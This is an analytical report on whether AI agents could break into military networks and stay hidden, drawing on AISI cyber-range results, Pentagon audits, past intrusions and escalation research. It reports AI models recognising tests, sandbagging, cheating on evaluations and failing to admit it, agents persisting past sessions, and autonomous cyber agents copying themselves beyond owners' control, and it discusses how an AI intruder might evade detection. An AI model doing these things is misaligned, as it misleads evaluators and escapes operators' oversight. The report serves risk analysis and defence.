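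The computing budget can change a score as much as the choice of model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose "log-linearly" with computing, meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget raised the score by about the same amount. It found no sign of this levelling off.

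A model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a larger one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI sets for its time horizons. AISI keeps that limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the horizons understate what the new ones can do. Anyone who compared an old model on a small budget with a new model on a large one would mistake some of the effect of the extra tokens for an improvement in the model.

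Models may also recognise that they are in a test, which AISI named as the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which the agent program OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on AISI's platform, identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite some precautions by AISI.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. It might behave more carefully than usual, which would hide a dangerous propensity. It might also attack freely because it believes nothing real is at stake, and so appear more dangerous than it is. In a test of capability, a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Better simulations reduce the problem, but testers cannot easily prove that a model believed the simulation was real.

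A model can also get a high score by cheating. AISI found that every model it had tested for this had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. A model that obtains a flag by exploiting the test's software has not demonstrated the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers need to read the records of successful runs as well as count the successes.

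## Could an AI get into a defended military network and stay hidden?

An AI agent could probably get into some part of a defended military network today. Human testers have done so for years, sometimes with simple tools, and the best models can now complete attacks that would take an expert many hours. It is much harder to judge whether an agent could stay inside unnoticed for months. AISI's cyber ranges measure whether a model reaches its target, and a run ends there, so they don't test whether the model could stay hidden afterwards.

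### What the range tests leave out

Nobody was watching when the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, but a military network has people who can disconnect a machine, change passwords or quietly observe an intruder to learn what it is trying to do.

An agent that fails 499 times on a test range and succeeds on the 500th attempt gets full marks, but on a monitored network those failures may alert defenders. A stricter test would deduct points or end the run whenever the agent set off an alarm. Some models might do almost as well by working more slowly, and others might do far worse, but the published scores can't show which.

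Military networks also run programs that few outsiders have seen, for jobs such as planning air missions or tracking munitions. Models are trained mostly on public text and code, which cover common office software far better than these programs. An agent could read any manuals it found on the network, so unfamiliar software would probably slow it down more than stop it. But each time the agent experimented with an unfamiliar system, it could cause a fault that someone investigates.

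The ranges also start the model inside the network. On an air-gapped network such as SIPRNet, a person, a device or an update would have to carry the attack across the gap, and the agent would then have to work without a direct internet connection.

Time may be the most important omission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a 1 percent chance of being caught each day. Its risk during a 15-hour attack, roughly the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, is about 0.6 percent. Its chance of staying hidden for 180 days is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 percent. If the daily risk is only 0.1 percent, that chance rises to about 84 percent. A difference in how carefully an agent behaves could therefore be too small to show up in a test of a day or two, yet determine whether the agent stays hidden for half a year.

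In practice, the daily risk of detection varies. An intruder that copies large files every night leaves far more traces than one that does nothing for weeks. If nobody reads the logs, the daily risk may be close to zero however clumsy the intruder is.

### How penetrable are military systems?

#### The auditors' findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, published its best-known warning about weapon systems in 2018. The report covered every service branch and space systems, and drew on nearly 30 years of published research, recent security assessments of particular weapons, and interviews at the Department of Defense, the NSA and weapons-testing bodies, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018). At the time, the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its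 major weapon systems, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

The GAO found that testers routinely discovered flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with relatively simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. The GAO also cited a 1991 National Research Council study and at least five later warnings that the Pentagon had largely ignored.

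These findings are weak evidence about the state of SIPRNet in 2026, because they concern systems designed well before 2018, and weapons more than the networks that connect them. But they do show that a military system can be expensive, secret and important without being well defended.

Later audits describe slow improvement. In March 2021 the GAO found that the armed forces had made progress, but that some weapon contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. Contractors have little reason to build protections that their contracts don't require. GAO (2026) listed 53 priority recommendations for the department in July, including one for the Navy to develop guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into weapon contracts and checking that contractors meet them.

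GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) examined 24 of the department's business IT programs and found that two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats and four had no plan for introducing "zero trust" by a 2027 deadline. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking users and devices after they log in, because its designers assume that an intruder may already be inside. The audit is only indirect evidence that someone could break in, since a missing plan isn't itself a vulnerability.

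#### The Pentagon's test office

More direct evidence comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons and networks work under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. It found that six could, four could not and two could in part, and attributed the shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities.

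Half of the 12 systems passed, up from 30 percent (40 of 132) over the previous nine years. But with so few systems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 79 percent, so the improvement could be due to chance. The office tests different systems each year and does not choose them at random.

The test results probably understate what a strong intruder could do. The office reported that certain networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers, and it rated only 16 of 26 test programmes as fully adequate. The testers may also be weaker than the enemy they imitate. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering 2019, described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the hackers of hostile states. Two years later the teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and could not routinely imitate sophisticated attackers, according to a report quoted by Breaking Defense (2022).

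By contrast, Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams were finding the Pentagon's networks harder to breach, although the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) doubted that defences were improving faster than attackers. In its assessments for 2022, however, DOT&E wrote that years of its work supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks. The following year, it found that relatively simple cyberattacks using radio signals had critically disrupted missions.

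The 2025 programme's most relevant evidence on staying hidden comes from six long-running campaigns, in which DOT&E had red teams keep access for extended periods, as a foreign intelligence service would. The teams used their access at military commands around the world to prepare for, and then target, activity in other regions. So skilled people can, at least some of the time, keep a foothold and extend it from one command to another. DOT&E gives its detailed results to network owners in classified form, so the public cannot know how often defenders noticed.

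The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would keep working under cyberattack.

All of these results come from human testers. They show that there are weaknesses to find, but an AI agent might miss some that a person would notice, or discover others that people have overlooked for years.

### How human intruders crossed boundaries and stayed unseen

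#### agent.btz: across the air gap

In 2008 someone plugged a flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, disclosed in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive. The code, known as agent.btz, spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.

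The NSA discovered agent.btz in October 2008, reportedly after noticing that the code was trying to contact a computer outside the network. The clean-up reportedly took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for part of that time. Military officials said in 2009 that they had spent more than $100 million in six months repairing damage from cyberattacks and other network problems, a figure that covers much more than agent.btz.

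The code crossed the air gap, but the gap seems to have made it much harder to use. Its makers needed a way to get stolen data out and new instructions in, and the attempt to make contact helped to expose the code. An AI agent on the same network would have had the same problem, unless it could make its own decisions without outside help.

#### SolarWinds: through a trusted supplier

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders hid malicious code in Orion updates that customers began installing in March 2020. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organisations received the code, but the intruders went further into only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

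The intruders' restraint probably helped them stay hidden. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. By then, some customers had had the code on their systems for about nine months, and the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for more than a year. The US government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. SolarWinds reported costs of at least $18 million in the first three months of 2021, and its customers had to pay to search their own systems.

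The Pentagon, which also used Orion, said it had found no evidence that its networks had been compromised. That may well be right, but organizations that had been compromised could honestly have said the same for most of 2020.

#### Volt Typhoon: years of ordinary-looking activity

US security agencies and their allies warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam, where the US has important bases. Military bases often buy power and water from civilian utilities, so an intruder can threaten a base without entering a military network.

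The group used valid accounts and the administrative tools already on its victims' systems. Security staff looking for malicious software had little to find, because the intruders' actions looked like an administrator's. The group was in the systems of one small Massachusetts utility for more than 300 days.

Removing such intruders is difficult. In early 2024 the FBI announced that it had deleted malware from hundreds of hijacked internet routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. This cut off a route the group used into its victims' networks but did not remove the group from them.

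These cases involved patient, state-backed people, and none shows that an AI could do the same. An agent's speed helped GTG-1002 and users of ARTEX, but it would have been of little use to Volt Typhoon, which succeeded by doing very little and taking great care. The Hugging Face agents did a lot and took little care.

### What would an AI need in order to stay?

An AI agent needs continuous computing power because it exists only while a computer is running its model, whereas a human spy who loses access can go home and try again later. The agent also needs credentials that keep working and enough communication to carry out its purpose. How it gets these depends mainly on where the model runs.

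| Arrangement | Needed inside the network | Needed outside | Where defenders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs outside and sends commands in | A small program or a working login | Computers that keep running the model, and an open link | Traffic crossing the network's edge; the AI company's records |
| The model runs inside | Powerful processors, storage and logins | Nothing, unless it has to report back | Unexplained load on servers; large unfamiliar files |
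| An AI wrote malicious code in advance, but no model is running | The code | Nothing, until someone collects the results | The code itself and its attempts to spread |

In the attacks on Taiwan and Thailand, the agent ran outside the victim's network. Such an agent leaves very little on that network, but everything it learns and every command it sends has to cross the network's boundary. If defenders cut the link, the agent can no longer act there.

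A model running inside the network could operate without an outside connection, but it would be hard to hide. Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need specialised processors that most office computers lack. A smaller model would fit on ordinary machines but would probably be less capable. Some classified environments already have the right hardware because the Pentagon runs authorised AI models there. An intruder using that hardware would compete with legitimate users for scarce, closely managed machines, and someone might investigate if the authorised models slowed down.

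Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, treats this shortage of resources as an advantage for defenders in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which defenders can easily search for flaws with the best model they can afford. An intruder can neither search it on the victim's machines nor send it elsewhere without risking detection. The advantage disappears for work that attackers can do on their own machines, such as studying open-source programs that the victim also uses.

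In the last arrangement, an AI may have done the skilled work, but it is no longer present. The code follows its instructions and can't respond intelligently to anything unexpected. An investigator who found it might be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Saying that an AI had compromised the network would be misleading, because the network would contain a program like agent.btz, even if a model wrote it.

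Wherever the model runs, an agent would have to keep replacing its credentials, because passwords change, staff leave and administrators close old accounts. Each replacement would give defenders another chance to discover it. US military users commonly log in with a smart card, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. If WIRED's account is right, the Accenture contractor's agent avoided the problem because a person with legitimate access gave it a login.

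#### Who keeps the agent running?

Operators who direct an agent pay for its computing and restore its access when something breaks. An agent acting on its own initiative would have to get this support without its operator noticing, or persuade somebody to provide it.

A government could easily afford to run an AI agent for months. At about $11 an hour, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 180 days of continuous operation would cost about $47,000, and an agent that was idle most of the time would cost far less. But running it on a company's account would produce a bill and half a year of records of what the model had been doing.

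The operator can also end the run without knowing about the intrusion. The attack on Hugging Face faded when many of the agents stopped at the same moment. To outlast that, an agent would need a copy of itself on other hardware, or later agents to find its notes and continue, as agents did on OpenAI's software store. That worked because OpenAI kept starting similar agents with similar tasks in the same place, but an intruder in a military network would have no such supply of later agents.

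### What would work against a hidden AI?

Military networks are divided by classification, by command and often by age. An agent that compromises a supply depot's website has not reached the intelligence network, and a 30-year-old logistics program may not be connected to any modern system. Old systems have known flaws that nobody will fix, but an intruder can exploit those flaws only after reaching the system.

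It is unclear how much protection the divisions give. In its 2025 assessments, DOT&E repeatedly observed that links between systems and between networks magnified the risk from a flaw in any one of them. The military's growing use of shared cloud platforms adds links. Physical access is another route across the boundaries. In nine physical security assessments, testers found weaknesses at several facilities that allowed cyber access afterwards. An AI acting alone can't physically enter a facility, so this route matters much less for it than for a state that has both AI agents and spies.

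AI agents also tend to leave a lot of evidence, such as the messages that the Hugging Face agents posted on their board. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider's records may show both what the agent did and what it intended, which investigators rarely learn about human spies. This evidence is useful only if someone looks at it, and OpenAI had records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal for weeks before it checked them.

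AI can help defenders look through more of this evidence. Lohn notes that large organisations collect so many logs and alerts that they throw part of the data away to spare their analysts. A model could read more of the data and might connect events that different teams saw separately. Smaller organisations, which have no one on duty at night, could gain the most. This would help the armed forces indirectly, by protecting their smaller suppliers.

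Lohn also sees dangers in relying on AI for defence. Attackers can craft activity that deceives a detection model, and a defensive agent that can disconnect machines could do serious harm if an intruder tricked it. He writes that more advanced AI has historically been harder to secure.

Results from exercises suggest that detection is improving in places. During a nuclear forces exercise in 2025, DOT&E saw measurable improvement in how US Strategic Command combined sensor data from separate parts of the nuclear command and control network. Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which is a good sign because there were certain to be attacks to detect. The office also found gaps in how units classified incidents and shared intelligence about them, which could keep reports of a detected intruder from reaching the people who could act on them.

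### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favours offence or defence, and have not reached a consensus. Many specialists believe that attackers have the advantage, unlike on land, where a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender.

Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier research. He also considered 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had gathered, on subjects such as how hard intrusions are to observe and attribute. He asked how AI might change each argument, and concluded that it would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He did not try to decide which side was ahead.

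Attackers need only one success, which favours offence, but they must also penetrate every layer of defence, which favours the defender. These arguments can both be true because they apply to different stages of an attack. To get in, an intruder needs only one weak account among thousands. To stay in and reach something valuable, it has to avoid every alarm along the way, while the defender needs to detect it only once. AI helps most obviously with getting in, because an agent can test many accounts and systems at once.

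The defender can also change the network. Administrators can move a server, close a connection or change what their tools search for, and an intruder may no longer be able to reach other systems from the one it has compromised. This advantage depends on the defender knowing the network well. Rob Joyce, when he ran the NSA's hacking operations, said that his team put in the time to know a target network "better than the people who designed it". An agent that can read every configuration file it reaches might gain that knowledge much faster than a human team.

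Another long-standing argument that defenders have an advantage is that attacks take time to prepare. Spies often establish access years before they need it, and Lohn cites a suggestion that Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine in 2022 were limited because the hackers had too little notice. If AI cut preparation from months to days, states would have less need to maintain access to each other's networks in peacetime. But the slowest step limits the speed of a campaign, and an agent that finishes its analysis in an hour may still have to wait three weeks for someone to carry a file across an air gap.

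Lohn called his April 2025 assessment preliminary, and several of its conclusions depended on whether AI agents would become reliable enough to work on their own. The Hugging Face and Zero Energy results have since resolved much of that uncertainty for agents used in attack, but not for those used in defence.

#### Patching faster in 2026

In 2026, AI tools were uncovering software flaws faster than administrators were used to fixing them. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that organisations were "patching at a rate never before seen in history", according to Information Age. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told the magazine that organisations used to test updates extensively and install them at quiet times, but now rushed them out for fear of an AI-assisted attack. Barlet's company sells protection against intruders, so he has an interest in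 people taking the threat seriously, but the outage on the NSA's internal network is at least consistent with his account.

Faster patching helps against an intruder who is still outside, but it does much less against one who is already inside with a working login, because the login remains valid after the flaw is fixed. An organisation that installs every update within hours also has less time to notice a malicious one, such as the compromised SolarWinds update.

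Defenders have to keep the network running while they patch it, and a failed update can shut down a headquarters. An AI agent loses only a few minutes when an attack fails. Military administrators may therefore patch vulnerabilities more slowly than attackers can exploit them, even with AI tools as good as their opponents'.

### What does a clean search show?

If defenders search a network and find no intruder, it is less likely that the network contains one. The better the search was at detecting intruders, the more that likelihood falls.

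Imagine 1,000 similar military networks, of which 50 (5 percent) have a hidden intruder. A search has a 40 percent chance of detecting an intruder that is really there and never raises a false alarm. It finds 20 of the 50 and misses the other 30. The remaining 950 networks correctly come back clean. That makes 980 clean results, 30 of which are wrong:

30 ÷ 980 ≈ 3.1 percent

So a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a compromise from 5 percent to about 3.1 percent, but does not rule one out. False alarms make little difference to this probability. If the search wrongly flagged 5 percent of uncompromised networks, it would be about 3.2 percent.

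The quality of the search and the starting estimate matter much more, as these further invented cases show.

| Chance of detecting a real intruder | Probability of compromise after a clean search, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A second search helps if it is independent of the first. Another search with a 40 percent chance of success would find 12 of the 30 remaining intruders and lower the probability to about 1.9 percent. But if the second team uses the same tools and looks in the same places, it will probably miss the same intruders, and the figure will stay near 3.1 percent. For example, repeated searches for malicious software can all miss a group that uses only valid accounts.

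Nobody knows the true numbers for a real military network. DOT&E's view that adversaries have already breached the Pentagon's networks suggests a starting estimate well above 5 percent for any kind of intruder. The estimate for an AI that broke in on its own initiative should be far lower, because there is no confirmed case and the AI would have to obtain computing power, communicate and get credentials without help. Finding an intruder would not immediately show whether it was an AI acting on its own initiative.

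After the NSANet outage, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that there was "no indication" of outside involvement, Information Age reported. He did not say how thorough the search had been, so his statement does not rule out a hidden intruder. Krebs, who thought the outage looked like a failed update, said Chinese hackers inside NSANet would either destroy it or stay so quiet that nobody would ever know.

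A search would find nothing whether a network contained a perfectly hidden intruder or no intruder, so a clean result would leave the probability of compromise unchanged, at 5 percent in the example. No clean result can raise that probability, so a lack of evidence does not support the claim of a secret compromise, however capable the supposed intruder.

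## What could follow from a hidden breach?

The most likely result of a hidden breach is stolen information. Worse outcomes require the intruder to do more after getting in, and interfering with nuclear weapons requires the most. A breach can do harm even if the intruder never uses it, because a government that finds it may stop trusting its own network or conclude that an attack is coming.

### From stolen files to nuclear command

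An intruder who wants to steal information only has to find valuable files and copy them out. Just Security cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. Files like these can show a foreign service whom it might recruit or blackmail, and nobody can take them back, whereas the owner of stolen war plans can change them after learning of the theft. An AI agent that broke in on its own initiative would have no spy agency waiting for the files, so the damage would depend largely on where it sent them.

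Altering logistics or sensor data is harder than reading it, because the intruder needs permission to change records and has to know what a believable false entry looks like. The false entry also has to survive cross-checks. A false stock figure may last until someone counts the shelves, but a false aircraft on one radar won't appear on the others that cover the same sky. Small changes could still do harm at the wrong moment. In a 1998 case called Solar Sunrise, intruders got into the US military's logistics and communications networks. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) recount in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that the general in charge of information operations feared that someone could disable one part of the system and hold up a deployment.

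An attacker preparing sabotage needs little more than a spy's existing access to wipe files, but to damage equipment in a specific way, it has to study that equipment from inside the network. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months and perhaps years of reconnaissance, and it would have been useless against North Korea's centrifuges. A review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine found that the attackers' long reconnaissance was a greater strength than their tools or expertise. After studying its target, the attacker has to keep its access until it wants to act. An AI agent could probably shorten the study, but attackers sometimes also test their code on replica equipment, which an agent inside a network would not have.

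Armed forces send orders by satellite, radio and cable. To cut their communications, an intruder has to disable several independent systems at about the same time and keep them down while staff repair them. Russia disrupted Viasat's satellite service as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan, 2022) called the role of cyberattacks in that war "negligible".

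To interfere with a weapon, an intruder has to get from an office network to the weapon's own computers, learn how their specialised software works, and act while the weapon is in use. Nuclear weapons also have codes, physical locks and crews who have to carry out the order. Causing a launch would therefore be much harder than delaying a warning or making a commander doubt one. Even so, a firewall weakness in the 1990s could reportedly have let outsiders send launch orders to US missile submarines in the Atlantic. Senior US commanders have since judged the cyber threat to nuclear command and control to be small, partly because much of the equipment is old and has few connections. That protection will weaken as modernisation adds connections and commercial software.

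### Why an unused foothold is dangerous

A commander who learns that an intruder has been inside the supply system has to ask whether its stock figures are right. Staff may confirm orders by telephone, take servers offline or rebuild them from backups. All of this slows the force down, even if the intruder changed no records.

The owner of a breached network also has to guess what the intruder wanted. The political scientist Ben Buchanan named this problem in his 2017 book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A "security dilemma" arises when one state arms itself for protection and so frightens its neighbours into arming too. Buchanan argues that computer networks make it worse. States develop most weapons at home, but a state that wants the option of a targeted cyberattack has to enter its rival's network well in advance, even if it is only planning for a contingency. States also break into foreign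 networks for defence. The NSA, for example, got into computers that Chinese operators were using for intrusions and learned their past victims and future targets. A state that discovers such an intruder cannot easily tell whether the purpose is defence, espionage or preparation for an attack.

The intruder cannot easily reassure the government it has breached, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that hackers made this switch before the first Ukrainian blackout. The intruder could promise to use its access only for intelligence, but it could break that promise at any time, and making it would reveal where its hackers were.

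The danger is greatest in a political crisis. States search their networks harder when they expect trouble, so they are more likely to find an intruder who has been there for years, and they have less time to investigate. Buchanan and Cunningham describe several reasons why leaders might then use force:

- They may fear that their forces will stop working if they wait.
- The crisis may already have convinced them that the rival is hostile, so they assume the worst about the intrusion.
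- Surprise may make them angry, and angry people tend to take more risks.
- The specialists who know how routine such intrusions are may not be in the room.

The argument is persuasive about why leaders would be alarmed. But it is a long way from alarm to an order to attack.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

A breach would cause the most alarm if the system also served nuclear forces. Strategists call this overlap "entanglement". A report by Carnegie Endowment teams from Russia and China lists several forms, including missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that are based together or share support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

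Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, is mainly concerned with command systems that do both jobs. An early-warning satellite that would report a nuclear attack may also help to track conventional missiles. An enemy might attack it to win a conventional battle and in doing so blind part of the nuclear warning system. Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear war:

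- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and uses them first.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes the attack on its satellites as a sign that the enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons.
- Damage-limitation window: the victim thinks it will soon lose the means to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and acts while it still can.

Acton's argument concerns attacks that damage such systems. A hidden breach may damage nothing, so the argument applies only if the owner believes that damage is about to follow. Suppose that an agent looking for satellite weather data gets into a ground station that also relays missile warnings. The weather data has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the operators see only an intruder in a warning system. In peacetime they could disconnect the station and spend weeks investigating, but during a confrontation they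 might have very little time, because a Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States.

### Do intrusions escalate in practice?

So far, cyberattacks have seldom led to escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham, who take the danger of escalation seriously, acknowledge that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between the two. Americans surveyed were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. One likely reason escalation is rare is that most cyberattacks do too little damage to be worth a war. Even NotPetya, a Russian operation in 2017 that caused a reported $10 billion or more in damage worldwide, did not lead any state to go to war.

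Leaders may also see an intrusion as a sign that a rival wants to stay below the threshold of armed conflict. Or they may see it as a serious threat but hold back because they could not win a war or are unsure who was responsible.

This record is good evidence about ordinary rivalry but much weaker evidence about a crisis between great powers. Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, described claims that cyber operations help to calm militarised disputes as extrapolations, because the studies behind them were not designed to answer that question.

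According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), states normally find cyber operations less threatening because they are temporary and covert and cause no casualties. This pattern might reverse in an acute crisis. A state that thinks war is likely anyway may be tempted to use its cyber capabilities early, since they work best by surprise.

#### If no state chose the operation

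Nearly all of this research concerns operations that people ordered. If an AI agent had broken in on its own initiative, only some of the reasons for restraint would still apply. Limited damage would still be a reason not to respond. Doubt about who was responsible might also make leaders more cautious, provided they knew that an agent could act without orders.

Other reasons would disappear. If nobody ordered an intrusion, the victim cannot infer from it whether a rival wants to avoid war. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain an AI agent working through a task. Governments can normally call off their own hackers, but they could not call off an agent they didn't know existed. If a government honestly denied responsibility, its denial would sound the same as a false one.

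Solar Sunrise is the nearest precedent. The breach happened during a period of high tension between the United States and Iraq, and several parts of the US government prepared to respond. Investigators then found that three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor were responsible. No state was behind the operation, and the United States did not use force. This is mildly reassuring, but the intrusion was not discovered during a major crisis, so officials had time to find the teenagers.

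The finding that intrusions rarely escalate probably holds for a peacetime breach that no one ordered. There is little evidence on whether it also holds when a government discovers such a breach during a confrontation, where blaming the wrong state could be disastrous.

### Could one side win with a first cyber strike?

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might produce a sudden "wonder weapon" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). AGI means AI with at least human-level ability across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre's example was a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back by cyber means.

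In nuclear strategy, a "splendid first strike" destroys a rival's whole nuclear arsenal. Mitre's version would disable only a retaliatory cyberattack, so the victim would still have its missiles, aircraft and submarines. Mitre said only that AGI might make this possible.

The first premise, that AI could find and exploit flaws on a very large scale, has become more plausible since he spoke, because models now do well on undefended cyber ranges. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyber operations have stayed small mainly because experts are scarce, and that AI agents will relieve the shortage. Sulmeyer names two other obstacles, attackers' difficulty in predicting the effects of their operations and complicated secrecy rules. He does not expect AI to change all three equally.

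The second premise, that one strike could disable every means of cyber retaliation, is much weaker. If a rival has 20 independent ways to retaliate and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of disabling all 20, the attacker would need about a 99.7 percent chance against each. A flaw that all 20 shared would improve the attacker's odds, but some of the 20 might be out of the attacker's reach. The rival's hackers could work from borrowed computers in another country, or already have access inside the attacker's own networks.

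The attacker also has to assume that the victim will not retaliate by other means. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that nuclear deterrence would limit what a country could gain from even a large lead in AI. As long as its rival could survive an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons, a nuclear first strike would be suicidal. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to locate submarines and mobile launchers. Breaking into a headquarters' network might help the attacker find them, but it would not destroy a submarine at sea.

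By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike has always been prohibitively expensive but never physically impossible, so a state with far better AI might one day afford one. This is a fair warning about the long term, but it relies on advances in sensors, weapons and missile defence as well as hacking, so it does little to show that a cyber strike alone could disarm anyone.

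The idea of a first strike can be dangerous even if such a strike is impossible. Mitre warned that what states believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. An article in Lawfare describes how a country that got AGI first might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. If a rival expected this and found a foothold in its command network, it could see the foothold as the start of the attack.

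### Could a state's own cyber weapon escape?

A first strike needs a government to order it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry more about a government losing control of a weapon it has built. They define a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a military. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one.

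The argument has three main parts. First, AI could already do most stages of an attack, so the remaining work was largely to combine them. Second, states would want such weapons to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, and competition would push states to deploy them before testing them fully. Third, an agent that copied itself across many networks could survive attempts to remove it, because the remaining copies could replace the lost ones.

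Later evidence supports the claim about ability. In 2025, AI systems were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 made those decisions themselves.

The claim about incentives is less convincing. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a MAICA could serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. But a dead hand deters only enemies who know about it and believe that it works. If a state proved that its weapon could black out a rival's cities, it would help the rival find and fix the flaws the weapon relied on. Dubber and Lazar make almost the same point when they explain why a ban would be hard to verify. Governments also have good reason to avoid a weapon they cannot recall, though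 at least one has released code, NotPetya, that spread far beyond its main target.

The survival of scattered copies is the most speculative part. Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile, and point to WannaCry and NotPetya, simple programs of a few hundred kilobytes that together caused more than $14 billion in damage. But those programs spread easily partly because they were small and needed no special hardware, unlike a capable AI model. Dubber and Lazar also argue that defenders might not notice a large model copying itself, since thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of companies undetected. Those thefts show how poor monitoring can be, but a copied model could still be detected after the transfer because it has to keep using someone's machines and electricity. They accept that slow connections would limit a model split across distant computers,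 but regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

Researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point share the concern about control. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than the means of deploying them responsibly are developing, a gap they call a "control deficit". After the incidents of 2026, it is easy to imagine a military agent exceeding its orders for hours or days. An agent that supported itself for years despite its owner's efforts to stop it would need abilities that no agent has publicly shown.

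### What does a breach reveal about an AI's aims?

A breach is good evidence of what an AI can do under the conditions in which it happened. It is much weaker evidence of the AI's goal, because the same access would be useful for very different goals. A password, administrator privileges and a way to keep access could help one agent find a spending table and another escape its operator's control.

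A label for an AI's behaviour can hide why the AI acted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies one of Anthropic's test incidents as "unauthorized resource acquisition". Claude was looking for a flag in a security exercise. Its instructions said that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could go, so it treated the real systems it met as part of the exercise. The label correctly describes what Claude took, but someone who read only the label might think Claude was gathering resources for itself.

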